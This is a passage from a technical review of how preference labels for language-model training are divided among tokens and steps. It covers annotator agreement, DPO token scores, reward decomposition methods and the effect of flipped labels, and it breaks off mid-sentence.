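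They trained the same model on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the results on 40 new prompts. The table gives Elo scores, which are ratings borrowed from chess. The gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Annotators' choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
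| Original response and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original response and its full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive edits, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The last method's 169-point lead over ordinary choices means that its answers should win about 73% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because there were only 263 comparisons among all the models, but an automatic judge with many more comparisons found a larger gap. The 22-point gap between full rewrites and successive edits is not statistically significant. So there is good evidence that highlights and rewrites beat plain choices here, but little evidence that training on each edit separately helps. Highlighting added little work for annotators, who took 455 seconds per pair with highlights and 419 without.

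This doesn't cleanly test whether location helps, because each rewrite also drew on the annotator's stated reasons and on the model's ability to fix a problem once someone had pointed it out. The researchers also used a different training loss for the edits, since DPO sometimes made the model collapse when the two versions were nearly identical. They first trained the model to imitate the full rewrites, which they couldn't do for the plain choices, although that step alone left the score at 1377, no better than the original.

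Each chain used a single annotator's marks, so the annotators never had to agree, which may be part of why the method works. If one reader dislikes a repetitive sentence and another hasn't noticed it, removing it pleases the first and probably doesn't bother the second. Most unmarked text also stays the same in both versions, so failing to mark a passage usually leaves out a training signal rather than adding a wrong one. The method would have problems where one reader dislikes a passage that another values. It's hard to tell from the highlights how often that happens, because the annotators marked nine disliked passages for every one they liked.

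### Steps of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning in numbered steps, annotators don't have to decide where each step begins and ends, but they may still disagree about which step went wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined this using physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the edge of what AI models could answer. In a pilot, six annotators studied nine worked examples and a training video, then independently checked 18 solutions. In the main study, physicists checked 174 solutions, and two AI models separately debated the errors in the same solutions.

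| Question | Pilot, agreement between people | Main study, physicists and AI | Main study, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% | about 0.90 |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% | about 0.58 |
| Which step has the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% | about 0.43 |

The last column is an estimate. For the first two rows, it assumes that both sides found correct answers and errors at the rates in the final dataset, which were 65% and 45%. For the third row, Yeadon and colleagues put the agreement expected from picking steps at random at 15.1%, so the corrected figure is (0.514 − 0.151)/(1 − 0.151), or 0.43. That row covers only solutions where both sides named a step. The main study compares people with AI models, so only the pilot measures how often people agree with each other. In both studies, agreement falls as the question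 gets more specific, and in the main study it still falls after correcting for chance.

In the pilot, agreement rose from 43.4% to 64.3% when the researchers counted neighbouring steps as matches. Some of that rise may be luck, because a wider target is easier to hit. If two people picked steps at random in a ten-step solution, they would match exactly 10% of the time and land within one step of each other 28% of the time. Corrected for those rates, the pilot's figures would be 0.37 and 0.50, a smaller improvement. Yeadon and colleagues made the same comparison for AI models that looked for errors without seeing the correct answer. The models' chance-corrected score was 0.199 for exact matches and 0.201 within one step, so accepting neighbouring steps gave them no advantage beyond luck.

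Even these figures are for an easier question than the one that matters for dividing a verdict among steps. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the first false step because they expected people to be less reliable at identifying the step most responsible for the final answer. In an example they gave annotators, step 2 misstates the height from which a body falls, using 2*R* where the problem has *R*, and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2, so anyone who used it to identify the step that ruined the answer would pick the wrong one, however well the annotators agreed.

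Under better conditions, people can agree almost perfectly on which step is faulty. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked people without special expertise to find the first mistake in solutions to word sorting, arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle. At least three people checked each solution, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. The researchers chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them are unambiguous, so this level of agreement is close to a best case.

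Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, report more than 95% agreement between two people on the positions of faulty steps in reasoning about sound recordings, and more than 85% on the type of error. This is the strongest recent evidence that step errors can be located reliably outside simple puzzles, but the conditions strongly favoured agreement. The two reviewers belonged to the research team, could see the correct answer, and checked 200 solutions drawn from those on which two AI models had agreed about every step. When the models disagreed about a solution, the team needed a third person to settle disputes and discarded the cases that stayed unresolved.

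Discussion also helps annotators agree. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators looked for the first error in solutions to science and logic problems. When they disagreed, they had two rounds in which to read each other's reasons and change their labels. All three ended up agreeing on between 72.0% and 92.1% of solutions, depending on the subject, after the team had discarded about 15% of the material. For physics the figure was 87.2%, which is not directly comparable with the 43.4% in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, whose annotators worked alone and on different problems. Reading a colleague's argument can expose a mistake, but it can also persuade people to give way, and the final agreement rate does not show which happened.

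Agreement also depends on the kind of fault. In *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked records of 200 coding tasks that AI agents had attempted, looking for 11 kinds of defect in how the agents worked. Their overall kappa was 0.65 before disagreements were settled. It was highest (0.77) for repeating nearly the same action although nothing had changed, and lowest (0.47) for available tools that agents had trouble finding and using. An annotator can spot a repeated action by comparing a few steps, but judging trouble with tools requires an idea of what the agent should have done. These figures measure agreement on whether a defect occurred anywhere in the record, so they are comparable to the 0.58 for whether a physics solution contained an error, not to the 0.43 for where the error was.

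Clear definitions raise agreement, but teams define errors differently. Yeadon and colleagues count a false statement as an error even if the solution never uses it. Zhao and colleagues told their AI annotators to call a step correct if its false claim played no part in the later reasoning or the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 physics solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. In eight, the error was in an abandoned line of thought or the model repaired it later, and in seven it was in a side remark. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, most of those 15 errors would probably not count. Two groups of annotators could therefore each agree perfectly among themselves and still give the same step opposite labels. A similar problem had arisen in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, where annotators discussing their labels disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

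### Shared verdicts and different reasons

Annotators who agree on which response is better may disagree on why. One annotator might prefer the Canberra answer for the fact and another for the history. Their preference labels would be identical, but the first would highlight "Canberra" and the second would highlight the clause about the compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. If every annotator were like one of these two, kappa for the choice could be 1 even though the two groups highlighted none of the same words.

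People can also agree on every flaw and still choose different answers. Suppose one answer is accurate but padded, and another is concise but has a wrong date. Two annotators might both mark the padding and the date as the only flaws, but choose different answers because they disagree about how serious each flaw is.

| | Points off for padding | Points off for the wrong date | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
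| First annotator | 1 | 3 | The padded one |
| Second annotator | 2 | 1 | The one with the wrong date |

The two annotators' highlights match perfectly, but their preference labels are opposite. With the votes split evenly, the model learns nothing from the pair about padding or dates, even though both annotators would like both flaws removed. An edited answer with neither flaw would have won both votes. CH-Wang and colleagues give much the same argument for their method. They say that a revision can be better than the original answer in every respect, which is rarely true of one sampled answer compared with another.

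Wu and colleagues' results fit this account. Their workers agreed more on each kind of fault than on which of two answers was better, which the researchers attributed to more concrete definitions. Only the comparison also requires people to weigh one fault against another. That weighing still has to be done before training, and Wu and colleagues did it themselves. They trained a reward model for each kind of fault and combined them with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. The combined reward therefore reflected the developers' priorities, and the annotators' differences over priorities no longer appeared in the data.

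*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) provides some direct evidence that people favour different kinds of reasons. It examined explanations for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. One annotator relied on inference from background knowledge in 30% of explanations, while another seemed to prefer surface paraphrase. Such differences make it likely that two people will sometimes give the same label for different reasons.

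The link between reasons and verdicts is less clear in preference data. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators gave a reason for each choice, such as the response being more helpful, accurate or concise. The association between these reasons and agreement among annotators just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), which is weak evidence either way. Reading behaviour was more informative, as annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed more often, while those who reread the text agreed more often. Going back and forth may indicate a close choice, but it doesn't show which words decided it.

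Developers therefore can't use agreement on preference labels to check a method that divides those labels among tokens. They need people to judge the parts of a response, and for ordinary prose those judgments are much more dependable for a clause or a sentence than for the exact words. Suppose a method gives "Sydney" a score of −0.4 and "largest" a score of −0.1. Annotators could confirm that the sentence is wrong, and many would point to "Sydney" if asked, but nobody has shown that they would agree on how much of the penalty "largest" should get.

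## How is one verdict divided among the tokens, and what does each method assume?

A preference label constrains only the difference between the total scores of two responses. To get token scores, a developer must therefore choose a rule for dividing each total, and two reasonable rules can give the same phrase scores of opposite sign.

### Many divisions fit the same label

Suppose a reward model gives a total score of 1.0 to an answer with four parts:

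1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra,"
2. "which planners built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne."
3. "Many people would say Sydney,"
4. "but they are mistaken."

Splitting a score of 1.0 equally among four parts of an answer gives each part 0.25. Scores of 0.5, 1.0, −1.2 and 0.7 also add up to 1.0, so they fit any label equally well. Asking more annotators to compare whole answers would not show which split is right.

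Rafailov and colleagues describe the family of divisions that fit equally well. Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the text before a token and $a_t$ for the token itself. Two ways of scoring tokens, $r$ and $r'$, are equivalent if there is a function Φ such that

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Φ gives a number to every piece of text, and one can choose it freely. Each token gains the value of Φ after it and loses the value before it, so the values in the middle cancel when one adds up a response:

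$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r'(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting value depends only on the prompt, which both responses share, so the margin doesn't change if Φ is zero for every finished response. In the example, the equal split becomes the other division if Φ is 0 at the start, 0.25 after the first part, 1.0 after the second, −0.45 after the third and 0 at the end. The third part, for instance, gets 0.25 − 0.45 − 1.0 = −1.2.

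Different openings of a text never lead to the same state, because the state is everything written so far. Φ can therefore have its own value after each opening, unlike in a board game, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position and must share one value of Φ. So if two rules score each token from the text up to that point and agree on every total, they differ only by some Φ.

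Equivalent scores also have the same optimal policy, because training aims for the highest total and their totals are the same. They would therefore produce the same model if training could reach the optimum. Several of the papers below prove that their method preserves the optimal policy. This rules out one kind of harm, but it is not evidence that the credit goes to the right tokens, since a rule that gave the whole score to the commas would also preserve the optimal policy. Where the credit goes matters because real training stops well short of the optimum, and a reward that arrives at the relevant token can make learning faster and less noisy.

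### Dividing a reward model's score

The table applies three rules to the four-part answer. The attention weights and the scores for unfinished text are made-up numbers.

| Part | Equal share | Share by attention | Score of the text so far | Change in that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The compromise | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| "Many people would say Sydney" | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
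| "but they are mistaken" | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

The third part gets 0.25, 0.6 or −1.2, so the rules disagree even about whether the model should write such a clause more often.

An equal share is the simplest rule. With *T* tokens, each gets

$$r_t = \frac{r(x,y)}{T}$$

Equal division assumes that every token contributed equally, which is nearly always false, but it can still work with many labels because the mistakes average out. Suppose winning answers get a total of 1, losing answers get −1, and each has ten parts. A filler phrase that appears equally often in both gets 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, so it averages zero. A phrase with 90% of its appearances in winning answers averages 0.08. However, equal division also rewards anything else that tends to appear in winning answers, as a later section discusses.

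Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look inside the reward model instead. Reward models are usually transformers, networks in which each position collects information from other positions. Attention weights set how much it takes from each, and they add up to 1. Chan and colleagues take the weights that the last layer uses when it computes the score, average them over the layer's parallel "heads", and rescale them so that the weights on the response add up to 1. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token *t*, then

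$$r_t = \alpha_t \, r(x,y)$$

Using the reward model's attention weights to divide the score among tokens adds almost no computation, because the model computes those weights anyway. The method assumes that the tokens with the largest weights contributed most to the score. That is doubtful, because by the last layer each position already contains information from earlier positions. A large weight on a later token could reflect information from earlier tokens.

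Attention weights are also never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total, and the rule can't give one part of an answer a positive share and another a negative one. The sign of the total is partly arbitrary, because shifting every score by the same amount changes none of the predicted preferences. Subtracting 2 from every score would change the total in the example from 1.0 to −1.0 and the third part's share from 0.6 to −0.6. Developers often shift the scores so that the average response gets zero. This is a sensible convention, but it gives every part of a slightly below-average answer a negative share, and the part with the most attention gets the most negative one.

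A third approach is to score the unfinished response after each token and take the differences. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, define a token's share as

$$r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including token *t*. The shares add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone, which is 0 in the table. If the prompt alone scored 0.4, the first part would get 0.1 instead of 0.5 and the shares would add up to 0.6. That makes no difference between two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting a constant from every score also makes no difference here, since it cancels. And unlike attention, the rule can give parts of the same answer opposite signs.

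Li and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The answer begins "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed" and has a total score of 0.8. The word "Yes" mostly answers the question, and it gets the largest share of the score.

The weak point is the score for unfinished text. The reward model learned only from annotators' comparisons of finished responses, so its training does not determine how it should score half an answer. In the example, the score falls from 1.5 to 0.3 after "Many people would say Sydney", perhaps because a response that stopped there would seem to offer Sydney as the answer. The next clause recovers most of the loss, though a reader would probably treat the two clauses as one harmless remark.

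The −1.2 would make more sense if the scores were forecasts of how the finished answer would turn out, because it would then mean that answers containing this clause usually end badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that changes in such a forecast are safe to use as rewards, meaning they lead to the same optimal policy as the original reward. Using the forecasts themselves as rewards is not safe. In the example, rewarding each part with the score of the text so far would add up to 3.3 instead of 1.0, because the model would be rewarded again at every step for having started well. Developers can estimate the forecasts by having a model finish the text many times, and the section on step labels covers the errors this adds.

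### Dividing by changes in probability

DPO has no separate reward model to take apart, but it has a token score of its own, the scaled log-ratio from the first section. Rafailov and colleagues show what this number means if training reaches its optimum:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

*V\** is the value of unfinished text, roughly an average of the rewards its possible continuations would earn, weighted toward the better ones. DPO's score for a token is therefore the token's own reward plus the change it makes to *V\**. This is the first equation of this section with *V\** in place of Φ, so DPO picks one of the equivalent divisions.

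Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the reference model writes "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. An answer with Canberra gets a reward of 1, an answer with Sydney gets 0, nothing written later changes the reward, and β is 1. The optimal model then writes "Canberra" about 80% of the time. The score for "Canberra" is ln(0.80/0.60), or 0.29, and the score for "Sydney" is −0.71. All later tokens score zero because the outcome is already settled, so this division is close to ideal.

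Now suppose the reference model already writes "Canberra" 99% of the time. The scores become 0.006 and −0.994. The difference between the two words is still 1, but the correct word gets almost no credit, because the model would have written it anyway. DPO's scores measure how far a token departs from what the reference model was likely to do, so they can look wrong to someone who expects the most important word to have the highest score.

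The sign of a DPO score can also be misleading. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average score at any position, taken over the tokens the reference model might write there, is never positive. In the 60/40 case, the average is 0.6 × 0.29 − 0.4 × 0.71, or −0.11. In their experiments on summaries, the total scores of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, although the margin between them grew. A token with a slightly negative score may therefore be acceptable, and one should compare its score with those of the alternatives at the same position rather than with zero.

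All this describes the optimum. With a finite number of labels, the scores also depend on how training moves the model. DPO gives every token of a chosen response equal weight, but the push on the model's raw output for a token is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.99 and "compromise" has 0.2, the push is eighty times larger for "compromise" (0.8 versus 0.01), for reasons unrelated to the annotator's judgment. The real effects are messier because similar tokens share parameters, but uneven scores alone don't show that DPO has found the important words.

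In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked token scores during DPO training and measured how much each one varied over the second half of the run. Scores varied more where the reference model's next-token predictions were more uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.86). They also cite earlier work that found DPO gives disproportionate weight to punctuation and line breaks. This may be partly because text can continue in many ways after a line break.

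### Asking a model which tokens are better

Instead of dividing the total, one can ask a language model about the tokens directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, use two prompts that each contain the question and the answer. One asks for a better version that stays close to the original, and the other asks for a worse one. The researchers don't generate either version. They calculate the probability of each token of the original answer under both prompts, $p_{\text{better}}$ and $p_{\text{worse}}$, and score the token as

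$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{worse}}}\right) - 0.5 = \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{better}} + p_{\text{worse}}} - 0.5$$

Contrastive prompting scores each token by comparing its probability under two prompts. A token with a probability of 0.3 under the first prompt and 0.1 under the second gets a score of 0.25, and a token that is equally likely under both gets zero.

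These scores don't have to add up to the response's reward, and they would be the same if the annotator had chosen the other response. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the DPO loss, which depends on the label, and add a term that raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The label determines which response the model should prefer, while the prompts influence which tokens should account for the difference between the responses.

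This method assumes that the model can already recognize what makes an answer better, and that the annotator cared about the same things. The prompts mention helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. If the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, asking for a more correct answer won't penalize "Sydney". And if an annotator chose an answer for its warmth, none of the four criteria fully covers that reason.

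### The size of the pieces

The division also depends on where one cuts the text. Suppose the third and fourth parts of the example, which together make up the remark about Sydney, counted as one. Under the prefix rule, the combined part would get −0.5, the sum of −1.2 and 0.7, and the other parts would keep their scores. DPO's log-ratios add up in the same way. Under the equal-share rule, each of the three parts would get 0.33, so the remark about Sydney would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and the other two parts would gain, although the answer had not changed.

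This happens often with real tokens, because a language model's vocabulary contains many word fragments. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, list "Brit", "cod", "neo" and "redd" among the tokens of Llama 3.1. If a name takes three tokens, an equal share per token gives it three times as much as a one-token name. DPO avoids that, but it may still divide the score oddly within a word. If "Sydney" is split into "Syd" and "ney", the second token is almost certain given the first, so nearly the whole score falls on "Syd". Yin, Yang and colleagues argue that a fragment's contribution depends on what comes after it, which makes it hard to score for a reward model that processes text from left to right.

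Their solution is to score segments, short stretches of text that form a unit of meaning. They look at how uncertain a language model is before each token, and start a new segment wherever the uncertainty (measured as entropy) exceeds a threshold. The idea is that the end of a phrase is easy to predict from its beginning, while the start of a new phrase is not. The reward model then gives each segment a score, and the score of a response with *K* segments is their average:

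$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

This average goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, so training needs only ordinary preference labels. Segments can be up to about twenty tokens long, and during reinforcement learning Yin and colleagues split each segment's score equally among its tokens.

Yin and colleagues' method assumes that surprise marks the boundaries of meaning, that an answer is as good as its average segment, and that the tokens within a segment deserve equal shares. The second assumption matters most. Suppose ten segments of an answer score 0.5 and one contains a serious falsehood and scores −2. The average is 0.27, which beats an accurate but dull answer whose segments all score 0.2. If annotators reject the answer with the falsehood, the model can fit their choices only by scoring that segment much lower or changing the other scores. Yin and colleagues chose the average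 after looking at examples in their data, where the winning answers contained more phrases that answered the question. They say that other datasets may need a different rule.

The averaging also creates a mismatch with the later training, because reinforcement learning adds up the segment scores. A response with twice as many segments of the same quality has the same average but twice the total. Yin and colleagues adjust each score by the mean and spread typical of its position in a response. Segments better than typical for their position still add to the total, so some reward for length may remain.

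When a single mistake ruins an answer, the score of the worst part may describe the failure better than the average score does, yet be a worse rule to train on. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, tested something close to this on Game24, a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers. Their model refines all positions of an answer at once, and a second network, the critic, gives each position a value. Training the model to raise the lowest value instead of the average reduced its best accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Han and colleagues explain that each update then taught the model about only one position.

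### Can enough labels settle the division?

A learner that sees only whole-response verdicts needs more data, by some factor, than one that sees a reward for each step. Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this factor grows only polynomially with the number of steps, which makes the difference much smaller than researchers had thought.

A route with a crossroads in the middle shows how this is possible. Travellers reach the crossroads by road A or B and leave it by road C or D. The data contain the total rewards for AC, AD and BC, but not for BD. If a learner's road scores reproduce the three known totals, any error on A must be matched by an equal and opposite error on C and on D. The total for BC then means that B has the same error as A. The errors on B and D therefore cancel, and the learner predicts the total for BD correctly. Only the division of the reward between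 the roads before the crossroads and those after it remains undetermined, and this is exactly the freedom that Φ describes.

The data covered each road, but not each route. With ten crossings in a row and two roads at each, there are 20 roads to cover but 1,024 routes. Jia and colleagues express the two kinds of coverage as ratios between the model one wants to train and the model that produced the data:

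$$C_{\text{route}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{step}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s,a)}$$

Here τ is a complete sequence of steps, and (*s, a*) is a single step *a* taken from a situation *s*. Each ratio is large if the new model often does something that the old one rarely did. The step ratio can never exceed the route ratio and can be exponentially smaller. For preference labels, the average error in the predicted margins is at most proportional to

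$$H^{3/2}\, V e^{2V} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{n}}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, where *H* is the number of steps, *V* the range of the total rewards and *n* the number of comparisons. Earlier bounds had the route ratio in place of the step ratio.

The result helps much less with a language model's tokens, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The proof relies on different routes passing through the same situation. In text, the situation is everything written so far, so two answers that differ in their third word never share a situation again. The last situation contains the whole response, so the step ratio there is essentially the route ratio, which can be enormous. If a new model gives each token of one 200-token answer a probability 10% higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1 to the power of 200, or about 190 million. The theorem is more useful in robotics,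 where a machine can reach the same position in many ways.

Neural networks generalize from one answer to another, as if different texts had situations in common, and this is probably why whole-response labels work as well as they do. But the theorem gives no basis for deciding whether two texts should count as alike.

Even where the coverage condition holds, the guarantee is only that the total reward a new model would earn can be estimated well. The learner in the crossroads example did this without knowing how to divide the reward between the two halves of the route. The theorem for preference labels also assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and some true reward, which would include any bias they share.

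A developer can also make the comparison narrower. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, points out that the two answers in a preference pair are usually written separately, so they differ in many ways at once. Jiang's method has a language model edit the losing answer, using the winning one as a guide, and change only what needs to change. It then trains on the edited answer against the original, with extra emphasis on the tokens that differ. This divides the verdict among far fewer tokens. But no annotator has compared the edited pair, so the method relies on the editing model to locate the fault. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues described in the last section, annotators at least marked the passages that the model then rewrote.

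### Do the scores fall on the right words?

The best-known evidence that DPO finds the right tokens is an illustration from Rafailov and colleagues. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had named a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 at a job interview and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary of this post, made a second version with an offer of 250,000 for a management position, and coloured each token by its DPO score. The false salary and the false job level stood out, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. The second error is especially interesting because the model could have marked down everything after the first.

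This shows that DPO can locate an error even when no errors are marked in its training data, but not how often it does so. The researchers planted the errors themselves, and an offer of 250,000 to someone who asked for 45,000 is easy to notice. They call the result qualitative and ask for a larger study.

Zhou and colleagues give three examples that point the other way. In one, DPO gave a positive score to a response entirely in capitals, although the user wanted only the first letter of "Test" capitalized. In another, DPO gave a positive score to a wrong answer where the right one was "one dog". In the third, it failed to give a positive score to the correct answer "4". Their own method got the sign right each time. The first two cases are real problems for DPO, because scores are negative on average and a wrong answer should score below zero. The third is weaker evidence, because a score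 near or even slightly below zero would be expected if the reference model was already likely to write "4". Three examples that researchers picked to illustrate their own method can't show which method is more accurate in general.

The set of high-scoring tokens also changes during training. Zhao and colleagues compared the tokens with the largest DPO scores, positive or negative, early and late in the same run and found a 56% overlap. In a separate run, they used their own method, which learns a weight for each token, and only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end. Two random fifths would overlap by 20%. If the 56% also refers to top fifths, as their analysis suggests, the chance-corrected overlap is about 0.45 for DPO and 0.17 for their method.

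Zhao and colleagues conclude that early estimates of which tokens matter are noisy and that methods should keep updating them. That is plausible, since DPO's scores all start at zero. They also report that the ranking of tokens grows more similar to the final ranking during training, but this is almost inevitable, because the last comparison is between the final ranking and itself, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. They acknowledge that DPO's division is only one of many equivalent ones. Their method measures a token's importance by the size of its score, and a different choice of Φ would change the sizes. In the four-part example, the third part is the most important by attention or by prefix scores, but no more important than the others under an equal split.

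Puzzles offer a cleaner test because a program can check every part of an answer. Han and colleagues trained their critic on Sudoku, among other puzzles, using only whether the whole grid was correct. Every position gets the same target, so even a correct digit counts as a failure if the grid is wrong. Any difference between positions must come from what the network infers from the grid. Using a critic with a separate value for each position gave 68.7% accuracy on Sudoku and 58.2% on Game24, compared with 64.1% and 51.2% for a critic with one value for the whole answer. With a larger model, the single value did better on Sudoku, at 79.3% compared with 77.9%. These figures measure how many puzzles the model solved, and a critic could improve them without assigning its lowest values to the wrong digits.

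The same experiments show how quickly such values can go out of date. When Han and colleagues stopped updating the critic while the puzzle-solving model kept learning, accuracy on Game24 rose from 44.0% to 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%. The model had found wrong answers that the critic rated as almost certain to succeed.

Most papers on token scores judge a method indirectly, by how well the trained model does on benchmarks. Several methods succeed by that standard. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Zhou and colleagues' method raised a Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 from 35.9% with DPO to 40.3%. When they used DPO's own token scores in place of the ones from their prompts, the win rate was only 36.9%. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model with the model it started from on Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers. The model trained with their prefix rule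 won 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for ordinary training with the reward at the end and 28.5% for attention weights. They suggest that attention doesn't capture what the reward model rewards. But when they trained a Llama 3 model to summarize Reddit posts, it won about 79% of the time with all three methods.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments shows why such results are poor evidence about which tokens deserve the credit. They added random noise to the token scores, with a spread as large as that of the scores themselves, and adjusted the last token to keep the total the same. Training on the noisy scores still worked better than giving the whole reward at the end. The noisy scores would have had a correlation of about 0.7 with the original ones, so the division was not arbitrary. But a method can place much of its credit on the wrong tokens and still do better on a benchmark.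 Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for someone who only wants a better model.

A direct test would compare token scores with passages that people have marked as good or bad. Zhou and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that they knew of no benchmark for token scores, and listed this as a limitation of their work. It would make sense to sum the scores over each sentence first, because people agree far better on which sentences contain an error than on the exact words. The test would also need a comparison with a model trained on shuffled labels, because DPO moves uncertain tokens more than predictable ones whatever the annotator chose, and false statements may often contain uncertain tokens. If the scores matched the marked sentences just as well after shuffling, the annotators' verdicts could not explain the match.

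## What does a randomly wrong label do to the tokens?

Suppose an annotator prefers the answer with "Canberra" but clicks on the one with "Sydney" by mistake. DPO then pushes down "Canberra" and pushes up "Sydney", along with all the other tokens after the point where the two answers first differ. One such mistake does little harm if hundreds of correctly labeled pairs also mention Canberra. It matters much more for a fact or phrase that appears in only a handful of pairs.

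Estimates of the flip rate ε vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5% to 20% as the range that covers most real annotation noise, while Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the rate at 20% to 40% in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. The worked examples below assume the same flip rate for every label, and their results are derived from the training formulas, not measured.

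### The same factor for every token

Write *m* for the score of the truly better answer minus the score of the worse one. If the label is correct, DPO multiplies the push on every token of the pair by βσ(−m). If the label is flipped, the answers trade places in the formula. Every push changes direction, and the factor becomes βσ(m), because the recorded winner now has a margin of −m. Without the constant β, the factors are:

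| Margin *m* | Correct label, σ(−m) | Flipped label, σ(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At the start of training, a flipped pair exactly cancels the effect of an identical pair with a correct label. Once the model favours the better answer by a margin of 2, the flipped pair has about seven times the effect of the correct one.

This weighting is deliberate. *Direct Preference Optimization* explains that it concentrates training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and that a version without it could make the model degenerate. But Wang and colleagues point out that mislabelled pairs often look like the ones the model ranks worst. As the model improves, each remaining mislabelled pair has a stronger effect on its training.

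A flipped label doesn't change the net push on an opening that both responses share, because the pushes from the chosen and rejected responses cancel whichever one is chosen. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, studied this in models that extract structured records from text, where the chosen and rejected records may differ by a single category name. After the first difference, even identical commas and field names follow different text, so their pushes no longer have to cancel. In the two datasets they used, only about 20% and 13% of the tokens determined whether a record was correct. A flipped label in such a pair therefore reverses the push on many tokens that don't affect correctness, as well as on the few that do.

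The cancellation also covers only the direct effect of an update. The same network weights predict every token, so an update aimed at one word can also affect the words before it. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ only in their last token. With a long shared opening, this indirect effect can make the probabilities of both answers rise or fall together. For a small training step, a flipped label reverses the indirect effect too.

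Scoring the parts of an answer separately doesn't help if the overall label is wrong. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) covers a version of DPO that weights each segment by scores for qualities such as clarity and correctness. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers still reverses the sign of the weighted difference used in training.

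Reversing a push isn't always bad, though, since even a correct label pushes down the harmless parts of the Sydney answer. The harm from a flipped label comes from the tokens that the correct label would have pushed in the right direction.

### When flipped pairs outweigh correct ones

Now take many similar pairs, all with margin *m*, of which a share ε have flipped labels. The average push toward the better answers is

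$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

The flipped pairs dominate once ε exceeds σ(−m). At a flip rate of 20%, the average push is 0.30 when the margin is 0, compared with 0.50 for clean labels. It falls to 0.07 at a margin of 1 and is −0.08 at a margin of 2. The balance lies at

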